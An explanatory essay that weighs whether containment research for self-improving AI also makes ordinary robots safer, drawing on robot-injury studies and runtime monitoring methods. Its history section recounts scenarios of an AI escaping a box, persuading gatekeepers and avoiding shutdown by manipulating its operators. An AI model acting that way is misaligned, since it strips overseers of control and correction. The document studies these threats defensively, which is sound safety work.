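# Does containment research for self-improving AI also make ordinary robots safer?

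## Containment research, robot safety and the claim that one helps the other

Containment research is a branch of AI safety. Researchers look for ways to watch, limit, stop and correct an AI system that might improve itself beyond its makers' control, or that might resist being changed or shut down. Ordinary robot safety is an older branch of engineering, aimed at preventing injury and damage from robots in factories, warehouses, streets and homes. A robot arm can crush a hand against a fixture. A cart can run into someone who steps out from behind a shelf. A bad software update can change how a machine moves overnight, while the people working beside it still expect it to move as it did before.

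Containment research and robot safety both build monitors, limits and stops, so some people conclude that work on containing self-improving AI also makes ordinary robots safer. Others think that talk of self-improvement distracts from the hazards that hurt people now. Anyone who chooses a safeguard or divides a safety budget has to take a view on this, which is hard because "self-learning robot" can mean four quite different kinds of machine.

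### Where containment research came from

Recursive self-improvement means that a system changes how it improves, so that its later improvements are more effective. A chess program that gets stronger by playing against itself is improving recursively only if it also rewrites how it learns and learns better as a result.

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in a passage reproduced in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He said the first such machine would be the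 last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers tend to omit this condition, as a Gizmodo article points out.

Good did not think the off switch would be enough. A timeline by lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes his 1970 argument that a clever machine could avoid being switched off by recommending its own operators, seeing that they were well paid, and later replacing them with robots. The timeline also includes the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 argument that locking such a machine up would fail too. He compared the machine to a person confined to a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly, who would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.

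People have also studied containment under the name of AI boxing, which means running a system on an isolated computer with few channels to the outside. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began playing the boxed AI in typed conversations with a human gatekeeper, and he persuaded some gatekeepers to let him out even though they stood to lose money. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, took this result as a reason to restrict conversation with a sufficiently capable system. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) They defined containment as preventing the system from tampering with its environment without authorisation, while keeping the testers' observations trustworthy. They also graded containment from light to heavy by how much it burdened developers, and thought light measures would probably not be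 enough for a system that had shown it could improve itself.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed boxing as one of several ways to limit what an AI can do. EA Forum's *Capability control method* gives the others as incentive methods, which arrange the system's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating; stunting, which limits its abilities; and tripwires. Bostrom contrasted all of these with methods that try to shape what the AI wants. By 2020 researchers had become more pessimistic about boxing. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reported a general view among them that nobody could keep a powerful system confined permanently, and cited a proof that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. Because that proof concerns arbitrary programs, it doesn't settle what an engineer can establish about a particular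 robot arm bolted to the floor.

Containment research has since grown wider than the box. Its methods fall into four families:

- Monitoring: a person or a program watches the system while it acts and judges whether something is going wrong.
- Tripwires: a preset condition, once met, automatically slows, stops or isolates the system.
- Corrigibility: the makers try to give the system a disposition to accept being corrected, changed or shut down.
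- Capability limits: fixed bounds hold down what the system can do, such as its force, speed, working area, network access or permissions.

Corrigibility is the odd one here, since it concerns the system's own inclinations and so belongs on the other side of Bostrom's line.

### How engineers protect people from ordinary robots

Robot safety starts with a risk assessment. Before a robot goes into service, engineers list the tasks it will do, the people who may come near it (including cleaners and the technicians who clear jams), and the ways it could hurt each of them. They judge how severe and how likely each injury would be, then reduce the worst risks first, preferably by changing the design to remove the hazard.

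Guarding deals with much of what remains. A fence keeps people out of the arm's reach, and an interlock on the gate stops the arm when somebody opens it. Where a fence would get in the way, a light curtain or a scanner can detect a person and trigger the stop. If a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the arm takes half a second to stop, the curtain has to be at least 0.8 metres from the danger, plus a margin.

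The last part is an emergency stop that works when other things have failed. It halts the machine by a path separate from its normal controller, so a crashed program cannot block it. Engineers usually build the circuit so that a broken wire also stops the machine.

The light-curtain calculation uses the arm's stopping time and the person's speed, regardless of whether the arm moved because of a worn sensor, a programmer's mistake or a badly trained neural network. This is a large part of why people expect safeguards from one field to work in the other. But a robot engineer plans for faults, mistakes and workers who prop the gate open, while a containment researcher plans for a machine that might look for a way around its safeguards.

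### Four machines under one name

"Self-learning robot" can refer to four kinds of robot. The first is trained on data before delivery and learns nothing afterwards. The second sends records of its work back to its maker, whose engineers train a new version, and people decide whether to install it. The third adapts on its own, for instance by storing a successful movement as a skill to reuse. The fourth improves its own method of improving. It might find that its usual way of diagnosing failures wastes effort, replace it with a better one, and make better repairs from then on.

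All four are learning robots in the sense that training on data shaped their behaviour. Only the fourth fits the old idea of an intelligence explosion, though a seller may also use the word "learning" in a brochure for the first.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues make the most careful attempt to sort these cases in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey from October 2026. They divide an improving robot into the part that performs tasks (learned models plus the software around them) and the "improvement procedure", which produces, tests and keeps changes. They then ask what the robot changes without human help, and whether the improvement carries over to tasks other than the one it practised.

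| Level | What the robot changes and keeps by itself | Where the gain appears | Everyday meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, or nothing without people driving the change | Not applicable | Frozen, or updated by its maker |
| L1 | How it performs a task | The same task | Adapts on its own |
| L2 | How it performs a task and how it improves | The same task | Changes its way of improving |
| L3 | How it performs tasks | Across tasks | Adapts on its own |
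| L4 | How it performs tasks and how it improves | Across tasks | Changes its way of improving |
| L5 | As L4, with each new procedure producing better results than the one before | Across tasks, confirmed by an independent evaluator | Recursive self-improvement |

The levels are stricter than they look. A robot that drops a cup, replans and picks it up has learned nothing by this standard, because the adjustment ends with the attempt. Zhou and colleagues define a task by its sequence of skills, so taking a cup from a table and taking one from the top of a cabinet are the same task. Fetching it from inside a closed cabinet is a different task because the robot must also open the door. Eureka, a system that writes its own training rewards, worked on 29 tasks, but its developers optimised a reward for each task separately and tested it on that same task, so the result doesn't show that gains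 carry over from one task to another. ASPIRE provides better evidence, because it built a library of skills from short tasks and then used the library on longer ones it had not practised.

L5 requires comparing a robot's revised improvement procedure with the one it replaced. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot places 60 out of 100 parts correctly, and its current improvement procedure would raise that to 70. The robot then revises the procedure. To show recursive gain, the evaluator goes back to the 60-part robot, gives the revised procedure the same experience and budget, and checks whether the robot gets beyond 70. If it only reaches 70 again, the revision gained nothing. The evaluator must also keep the tests out of the robot's reach, because a robot that can rewrite them may learn to pass them without improving.

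Zhou and colleagues found no robot in the literature that meets this standard, even though they accept evidence from physics simulators as well as from real machines. In a second survey, *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, Dong, Xia and colleagues (November 2026) found that most of the work they reviewed achieves some kind of self-improvement, but that few systems update the improvement process itself. The two surveys don't rule out the possibility that a company has built such a robot without disclosing it, but a robot sold as "self-improving" in late 2026 is almost certainly one of the other three.

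A program can try a thousand changes to itself and restore a backup after each bad one. A robot has to move real objects in real time, its sensors detect only part of what happens, and a failed trial may break it or hurt a bystander. Even finding out whether a change helped takes many repetitions on slow, expensive hardware.

### Software has moved further

In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the study in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reporting that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building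 AI*.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Early in November, the company stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concludes from her reading of the report that Anthropic has probably crossed it already.

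This is not yet recursive self-improvement by the robot survey's standard, because people still run the research. But it is much closer than anything in robotics, and a rough calculation by Cotra helps to explain why. She treats the discovery of better algorithms as depending equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In that model, multiplying labour by nine while experiments stay fixed speeds up discovery only threefold, the square root of nine. A robot laboratory also needs time on physical machines, which AI assistance does much less to increase. If physical trials had a weight of four fifths in the model, instead of the half given to experiments, the same ninefold labour would speed up discovery by a factor of only about 1.6. The four fifths is a guess for illustration, but it seems right that the speed-up would be smaller in robotics.

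Software progress still reaches robots, though less dramatically, through model replacements. Dong and colleagues report that in 2026 general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5, began issuing low-level commands directly to robots, with the models' learned weights fixed. The model stays the same while the robot works, but the robot's behavior can change when its maker installs the next model, and models are now changing fast. For most owners, the practical question is therefore who checked the new version and against what standard.

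### The two positions

The argument that containment effort is misdirected starts from that empty top level, since no surveyed robot improves recursively. Robots without this ability already injure people, mostly in ways that a fence, a stop or a better maintenance routine addresses. Engineers' hours and test time are limited, so containment work can take time away from these measures. The term "self-improving" can also do harm. A plant manager who hears it applied to an arm may question the vendor about runaway intelligence and forget to ask who can reach into the cell while the power is on. People who hold this view object to presenting the study of recursive self-improvement as protection for the worker next to the arm, but they can still accept that it is possible and that some people should study it.

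The opposing argument is that the same safeguard can protect people from different causes of harm. A force limit caps the pressure on a trapped hand whether the command came from a scheming AI or a loose connector. Ordinary robots that learn also change after delivery, so somebody must approve the changes. Methods designed for a system that rewrites itself ought to work for one that its maker rewrites every month. There is also an argument for starting early, which Babcock and colleagues made because standards take years to settle and safety-critical software needs long inspection before anyone should trust it. Research at one laboratory is now running at perhaps double speed, so their advice looks better than it did in 2016.

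The first camp has a good reply to the force limit example. Robot engineers were limiting force long before anyone worried about containing AI, so the limit may show only that robot safety research helps robots. The second camp can answer that a force limit works equally well wherever the method came from. That is true, but the method's origin matters considerably when deciding which research to fund next.

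Both positions are too broad, because some containment safeguards would make ordinary robots safer and others would not. Babcock and colleagues wanted a container that could restore the hardware to a pristine state after each test, which would also help when a robot has received a bad update. They also wanted it to stop an AI from signalling to the outside world through radio interference, which would not prevent injuries from ordinary robots. It is therefore more useful to assess the carry-over of each safeguard, meaning the protection that something built for one problem gives against the other. This has to be weighed against displacement, meaning the money, people, test time or attention that one kind of safety work takes from the other. A containment monitor might prevent two injuries a year at a warehouse, but if the same money would otherwise have bought guards that prevent five, the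 warehouse has three more injuries a year. Both sides would be right in that case, since the method carries over but the money would have prevented more injuries if spent on guards.

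## What injures people around robots, and how to test a safeguard against it

Robots at work kill and seriously injure people mainly by hitting or trapping someone who has come within reach, often to fix the machine. Compensation claims also include many strains and falls, which no safeguard on the robot would have prevented. A containment safeguard makes ordinary robots safer only if it reduces the harm from accidents such as being hit or trapped by a robot, so anyone judging one needs to know how often each kind of accident happens and how it happens.

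### The injury record

The largest studied collection of robot injury claims comes from Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the state's files for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless". Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 claims found and kept the 1,076 that involved a robot. Most of the injuries were minor, and in 85% of the claims the worker missed no more than seven days of work.

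Contact with an object or equipment caused 623 of the injuries, or 57.9%. In 301 of these something struck the worker, in 165 the worker bumped into something, and in 144 a machine or object caught or squeezed part of the body. Overexertion, such as straining the back while loading parts, caused another 222 (20.6%). Falls, slips and trips accounted for 114 claims, and harmful substances or surroundings for 93. Reviewers could tell whether the robot had power in 724 claims, and in 202 of those it had none.

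Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have contributed, which is plausible. But they had no reliable employee counts and could not calculate injury rates, so the fall could also mean that fewer people worked near robots. The files also leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Claims from the service sector rose slightly, but 98 of the 158 service claims came from agency workers placed in factories, so the rise is not good evidence that robots were spreading to shops and hospitals.

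Deaths are much rarer. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths involving robots in 26 years. In 32 of them (78%), a robot moving under its own power hit or crushed the person. At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance on the robot. The census describes the maintenance in 17 of these deaths, and in 12 of those it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Maintenance was recorded in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that, though part of the rise may come from the longer descriptions the census has allowed since 2011.

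Most of these deaths involved traditional industrial robots. For these, Layne recommends keeping people out of the guarded area and, during repairs, shutting off all power and using lockout and tagout. In lockout, each worker who enters puts a personal padlock on the power switch and keeps the key until they leave. The tag shows whose lock it is.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that employers submitted to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for 2015–2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mostly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, typically breaking a person's leg or foot. The study calls for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single limb, since a sensor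 that reliably detects a whole person may still miss a hand.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) has the most useful figures on causes. It covers 369 accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019 in which a robot injured an operator. Robots trapped or crushed the person in 191 cases and collided with them in 134. Operation accounted for 46% of the accidents, maintenance for 43%, and installation or preparation for 11%. Lee and colleagues say the workers injured during operation were doing abnormal jobs, such as pulling out a foreign object without stopping the robot properly.

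Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour. In 148 of these, workers went into a dangerous place or reached for a dangerous part, which the study links to heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines. The design or installation of the machines also contributed, because they kept moving when a hand went in. An engineer can change that more dependably than training can change a worker's habits under a deadline. Lee and colleagues also examined three risk assessments from Korean electronics manufacturers, which together listed 70 hazards but left out job stress.

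### Recent incidents and the gaps in the older figures

All four studies count only people injured at work, and none covers the years after 2022. So they miss injuries from robots at home and almost everything about humanoids in public. They also end before large AI models began sending commands directly to robots.

On 1 June 2026 a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach at a Children's Day event in a botanical garden in Urumqi, in western China. The robot, a Unitree G1 weighing a little over 30 kilograms, was performing a programmed kung-fu routine when the child came within range. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, reports that the organisers said the boy was not seriously hurt. Kowal also mentions a March video of a humanoid hitting a child in the face during a dance show, again without serious injury.

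*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reproduces a Reddit post titled "Robot goes rogue and kicks child", but also reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". If the engineers are right, this was the same kind of accident that happens in factories, where a person stands within reach of a machine that is following its program. A barrier beyond the reach of the robot's foot would have prevented it. The boy was not a worker, so none of the four studies would have counted him even if they had covered 2026.

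A death in South Korea in September 2026 is closer to the older pattern. NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) describes the accident from a company filing. Two workers at a food factory in Goseong went into the area of a robot palletiser (a machine that stacks goods on pallets) to look at a fault. One came out, believed the other had too, and pressed the reset button. The machine crushed the upper body of the man still inside, a contractor's employee in his forties, and he died four days later.

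설 (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, adds that the workers had instructions to leave before the restart, and that the man had stayed to tidy products on a pallet. According to 최 (2026), in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*, the labour ministry found that nobody had applied lockout and tagout, and that the man's usual job was driving a forklift. If he had put his own padlock on the power, his colleague's mistake would have had no effect. The police and the ministry were still investigating at the end of September, so the details may change.

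As far as the reports show, neither the kick nor the palletiser death involved a robot controlled by a large AI model. That is weak evidence that AI-controlled robots are safe, because few of them have been at work for long and accident reports would hardly reveal whether one was involved. The Ohio claims describe each accident in one to three sentences. Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number to reports, which indicates how far the reports are from recording which version of its software was running. If a bad update made an arm swing wider and break someone's wrist, the person filing the claim would probably write that a robot struck the worker.

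Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards. The review also found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

Even with better reporting, injury figures would count only the accidents that existing safeguards failed to prevent. They would omit the injuries prevented by a fence that has kept people out of a robot cell for twenty years. In some industry, robots moving at full speed may rarely crush people because the fences are good, and these accidents would become common again if the owners took the fences down. The figures are therefore a better guide to where to add a safeguard than to which existing one a factory could remove.

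### Three questions to ask about a safeguard

For each family of containment safeguards, the carry-over to ordinary robots depends on the answers to three questions:

- Does the failure that the safeguard addresses occur in the injury record, or in credible new incidents?
- Does the safeguard still work when nothing is trying to defeat it, as with a worn sensor or a hurried worker?
- Does it act at the right place and in time?

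The question about occurrence keeps people from counting injuries that nobody has suffered. Trapped hands and unexpected restarts easily pass this test, but none of the four studies includes a robot that resists being switched off. Such resistance may still deserve research, but the case for that research has to rest on laboratory results and argument, and nobody should budget for it as a way to prevent injuries this year. New incidents matter because the record is old, and they count for more when reporters or investigators have established how the injury happened. A video of a robot flailing is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether a sensor failed, a person pressed the wrong button or somebody staged the scene.

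A safeguard that can stop a cunning adversary will often stop a worn part too, as a hard limit on force does. But some containment methods look for signs of bad intent, and an ordinary fault has none. Suppose an encoder, the sensor that measures a joint's angle, wears until it is wrong by one degree. On an arm 1.5 metres long, that shifts the gripper by about 2.6 centimetres, which is enough to trap a finger against a fixture. A monitor that reads an AI model's written reasoning for signs of deception would find nothing, because the reasoning relies on a faulty reading and contains no deception.

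Hurried workers cause a different problem. If a safeguard stops the line ten times a shift for no reason, at three minutes a time, the shift loses half an hour of production, and sooner or later somebody will tape over the sensor. Designers of a containment test can accept many false alarms because a researcher is standing by to investigate each one, but a night shift rarely has anyone to do that.

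Where a safeguard acts can matter as much as whether it works. *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, in The Machine Record, an online register of machine incidents, describes a 2019 OSHA case in which a worker went into a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door behind him. With the door shut, the machine was in the same state as when the cell was empty. The robot arm then hit him and ruptured his intestines.

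Sometimes the safeguard is absent. In 2021 a worker lost a finger while loading a robotic weld station that had no light curtain (The Machine Record, *Employee Amputates Finger While Loading Robotic Weld Fixture*). The description mentions a pneumatic fixture, so the clamp that holds the parts may have caused the injury, rather than the robot. If so, even an excellent monitor on the robot's controller would not have covered the machine that injured the worker.

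The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 2018 death that clearly shows when a safeguard must act. A 63-year-old worker had adjusted a sensor inside a robot cell and asked the operator to restart the equipment so he could check the repair. He watched two full cycles without trouble. During the third, he stepped into one robot's area, and the robot came down on his head and pushed it onto the fixture below. Any safeguard would have had to act between his step and the blow, and the only person at the controls had restarted the machine at his request.

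The light curtain in the earlier example had to be 0.8 metres from the danger. If an AI model replaces it and takes a second longer to respond, the person covers about 2.4 metres before the arm stops, which in many cells is further than the distance from the gate to the robot. Slower safeguards can still work when there is more time to act. A check that takes a week is too slow to protect a man who has stepped under an arm, but it is quick enough for a software update that the factory plans to install next month.

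### Random faults and deliberate opposition

Robot engineers and containment researchers ask for different kinds of evidence because they expect different kinds of failure. Random faults, such as a relay sticking or dust covering a lens, aren't deliberately timed, so engineers can estimate how often they happen by testing.

Suppose a tester triggers a stop 3,000 times and it works every time. A stop that failed once in 1,000 attempts would pass all 3,000 trials only about 5% of the time, so the tester can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000, as long as the trials resemble real use. Engineers can then combine rates. If each of two sensors misses a person once in 1,000 approaches, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million approaches. If one miss in twenty has a cause that affects both sensors, such as steam, the rate is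 fifty times higher, about one in 20,000, but a factory can still plan for it.

These calculations stop working when someone is looking for the weak point. Suppose a scanner misses people who approach from one narrow angle, and one approach in a million comes from there. With 1,000 approaches a day, the scanner will miss someone about once in two years and nine months. An opponent who knows the angle can use it on the first day and again on the second. The chance that the 3,000 trials would have included an approach from that angle is about 0.3%. A second scanner of the same make doesn't help much, since it probably has the same blind angle.

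Evidence that a safeguard can withstand deliberate opposition therefore comes from attack testing. A skilled team tries to defeat the safeguard and reports what it tried, how long it had and how much it knew about the design. A successful attack proves that the safeguard has a weakness, but a failed one is harder to interpret because a better team might have succeeded with another month. Containment researchers mostly think of the opponent as an AI system, but people can attack robots too. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, reports a test in which a hacked humanoid stabbed a stand-in for a human hand.

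Attack tests and failure-rate data cannot replace each other. A monitor that has survived every attack may still have a power supply that fails after eighteen months, and an attack team has no reason to test it for that long. A stop function with a low failure rate may depend on a network message that an intruder can block. If a vendor cites attack tests to sell a factory a monitor, the factory should still ask how often the monitor misses a person in ordinary use.

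Workers who get round a guard fall somewhere between failing parts and attackers. They do it on purpose, but their aim is to clear a jam and get on with the job, and they would still be glad if the guard protected them. Their behaviour is predictable enough for engineers to measure its rate by walking round the plant and counting propped gates. Unlike a relay's failure rate, this rate changes with how annoying the safeguard is. Treating these workers like attackers would be a mistake. If a factory responds to propped gates by fitting stronger locks, people may climb the fence, whereas a quicker way to clear jams would have left them no reason to.

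### Which accidents the four families could have reached

The Korean figures allow a rough sorting of accidents by the kind of safeguard that might have prevented them or made them less severe. The result is an estimate because Lee and colleagues published totals rather than individual cases, and they did not have containment in mind.

Under unsafe behaviour, they list 148 accidents from access to dangerous places, 63 from excessive movement by the worker and 13 in which someone else operated the robot. Under unsafe conditions, they list 35 from wrong operation or malfunction, 29 from troubleshooting without a complete stop and 26 from breakdowns and faulty repairs. They give no further detail on the remaining 55.

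A tripwire that detects people could in principle have acted in 190 cases: the 148 access cases, the 13 cases of operation by somebody else and the 29 troubleshooting cases. A monitor that watches the robot's own behaviour had something to detect in at most 61 cases, the 35 and the 26. The true figure is lower, because the 35 include mistakes by workers as well as malfunctions. A limit on force and speed acts on the blow itself, so it is better to count those cases by type of accident than by cause. Crushing and collisions together account for 325.

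| Safeguard | Accidents it could have acted on | Estimated upper limit, out of 369 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of the robot's own behaviour | Malfunctions, wrong operation, breakdowns | 61 | 17% |
| Tripwire that detects people | Entry, restart by somebody else, troubleshooting without a full stop | 190 | 51% |
| Capability limit on force and speed | Crushing and collisions | 325 | 88% |
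| Capability limit on network access or permissions | None that the categories identify | 0 | 0% |
| Corrigibility | None that the categories identify | 0 | 0% |

The rows overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. They are also upper limits, some much looser than others. Lifting a car door can take more force than a hand can safely withstand, so a real force limit would have helped in far fewer than 325 cases. The 190 is also too high, because some of those cells must already have had a guard that somebody got past. In Ohio, reviewers could tell from 486 claims whether the robot had a cage, and it did in 150 of them (31%). If the same share held in Korea, about 59 of the 190 accidents would have happened despite a cage.

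Safeguards in the same family can differ widely in how many accidents they apply to. A force limit and a limit on network access are both capability limits, but the force limit is relevant to most of the Korean accidents and the network limit to none that can be identified. A tripwire triggered by a person's presence might have acted in half of the cases, while one triggered by an AI system copying its own files would have acted in none. The count for corrigibility is zero because these accidents date from 2009 to 2019 and the study describes no robot that resisted correction. We can infer little from that zero about robots built later.

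The Korean study also makes robot safeguards in general look more useful than they are, because it concentrates on sudden injuries that robots inflicted on operators. The Ohio claims include back strains as well. None of the four families would have helped the 222 workers who overexerted themselves, and they would probably not have helped with most of the 114 falls, the 93 exposures to harmful substances or surroundings, or the 2 fires and explosions. Together these make up 40% of the claims and 57% of their $8.3 million cost, though the cost share depends heavily on five construction falls that account for about half the cost of all falls. A hoist for loading heavy parts would probably have helped the workers with strained backs more than any monitor.

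In Ohio, something struck or trapped the worker in 445 claims, or 41% of the total. Some of those robots had no power. If the share without power was the same as in the claims where reviewers could tell, about 320 of the 445 involved a powered robot, or 30% of all claims. So the four families might have made a difference in three or four of every ten Ohio claims, compared with almost nine in ten of the Korean accidents. Most of that gap probably comes from what each study counted, so a buyer who hears that a safeguard addresses "88% of robot accidents" should ask whether the total includes injuries such as strained backs.

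## Monitoring a robot while it works

A runtime monitor watches the robot's own behaviour while it works. By the rough count from the Korean accidents, it would have had something to detect in at most 17% of cases. How many of those it would have caught, and how often it would have stopped a robot that was working properly, depend on how it turns measurements into alarms.

### From measurement to alarm

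A simple monitor compares the current in a joint's motor with the current the planned movement should need, and stops the arm if they differ too much. This works for a jammed gearbox, but less well for a robot run by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Such a robot can put a cup down smoothly in the wrong place while every motor current stays normal.

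*SAFE* (2025) instead monitors the model's internal features, the numbers the model computes just before it outputs a movement. At every step, a small second network converts these numbers into a failure score. In one version the score is a running total, so many slightly suspicious steps add up. The researchers trained the small network on recorded runs labelled as successes or failures, and didn't need to mark when a failed run went wrong. The extra computation takes less than a millisecond.

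The next step is to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets the threshold at the highest score reached in any of 19 successful runs. If a new successful run resembles the old ones, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the top score, so the new run has a one in 20 chance of setting off a false alarm. This is the 5% rate the researchers wanted. The method is a form of conformal prediction. *SAFE* uses a version in which the threshold changes during the run, because a running total is naturally higher near the end.

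The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the researchers might have collected. With a single set, there is about a 14% chance that the true rate is above 10%. A bigger limitation is that the calculation uses only successful runs. It limits how often the monitor interrupts good work but not how many failures it misses, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet the target.

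After an alarm, the robot in *SAFE* either abandons the task or waits for a person to take over. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) compared some other responses by returning simulated robots to saved points in failed runs. In 14 of one model's 66 failed runs, there was at least one point from which carrying on still had a reasonable chance of success. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, lets go of what it is holding and draws back. In the other 32 runs, neither response would have rescued the attempt, however early the alarm came. The script also reduced the chances of recovery in some tests with weakened models, so an alarm that triggers the wrong response can be worse than no alarm.

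### Backup controllers and barrier functions

In the Simplex arrangement, an alarm switches the robot to a different controller. The main controller does the work and can be as complicated as its makers like. The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, and may do nothing except brake. A monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the robot to safety from its current position and speed, and switches to the backup just before that becomes impossible.

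Suppose a cart moves at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 1 metre to stop. If checking and switching take 0.2 seconds, it travels another 0.4 metres first, so the monitor must switch to the backup when an obstacle is 1.4 metres away, plus a margin. As with the light curtain, the reason the robot is heading for the obstacle doesn't matter, provided the main controller can't interfere with the monitor or the backup.

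The guarantee covers only hazards the monitor can measure. It also assumes that the brakes work and the backup's final state is safe. Stopping is safe for most carts, but a humanoid that cuts its motors while carrying a box will fall over. An arm that freezes with someone's hand under it keeps the hand trapped.

Control barrier functions correct the main controller gradually, without a sudden switch. The engineer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The robot must then obey

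dh/dt ≥ −αh

Under this rule, the safety margin may shrink at a rate of at most α times its current size, so a larger α lets the robot approach the edge faster. A margin that starts at h₀ is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, which never reaches zero.

Let h be the distance to a person minus half a metre, and let α be 2 per second. At 1.5 metres from a person standing still, h is 1 and the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 0.6 metres it may approach at only 0.2 metres per second, and at half a metre it must stop. To apply the rule, engineers write the robot's motion as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is its state, u is the command, f is how it moves without a command and g is the effect of the command. The condition becomes

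∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

Many times a second, a program finds the command closest to the main controller's among those that satisfy this condition, and sends it to the motors.

The proof assumes that such a command always exists. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot must stop approaching when they are 1.3 metres apart, and after that it must back away. An arm bolted to the floor can't do that for long. The proof also relies on correct measurements. If the camera places the person 20 centimetres too far away, the robot stops at 30 centimetres instead of 50. My example also assumes the robot can change speed instantly, whereas a heavy arm needs a function h that includes its braking distance.

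### How well current monitors detect failures

Simplex and barrier functions work only for hazards that engineers can write as a formula. Nobody has a formula for whether a robot has misunderstood what it is doing, so researchers train monitors such as *SAFE* from examples.

On simulated tasks that were not in its training data, the better version of the *SAFE* monitor scored 78.0 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The best alternative scored 73.9. A score of 78 means that, given a random failed run and a random successful run, the monitor rates the failed one higher 78% of the time. The researchers also tested it on a real arm with 13 tasks, using 30 successes and 30 failures for each. It raised alarms after the robot froze or an object slipped from the gripper. Such alarms can save time, but they come too late to prevent an injury if the dropped object has already hit someone.

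The false-alarm guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested runs that differed, by adding clutter, moving objects and rewording instructions. They improved the results by including similarly altered runs when training the monitor and setting its threshold, though they say this doesn't restore the formal guarantee. In real-robot tests with one of the two robot models, *SAFE* scored 0.41 and the improved monitor scored 0.54 on a measure that combines catching failures with avoiding false alarms. A rule that declared every run a failure scored 0.73. More than half the test runs failed, which raises that rule's score, but a factory would still have reason to hesitate before buying either monitor for that robot.

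*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor called Sentinel that needs no examples of failure. The robot plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel measures how much the overlapping parts disagree, adds up the disagreement over the run and flags a failure when the total exceeds a threshold. This quickly catches a robot whose plans keep changing but misses one that is consistently wrong, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing.

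The two parts work better together. In simulated tasks where the robot mostly failed in a consistent way, the disagreement score alone caught 44% of failures. The combination caught 93%, but its false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. On a real robot pushing a chair, the combination caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. This is encouraging, but a monitor that catches only three in four failures would still catch all 10 about 6% of the time.

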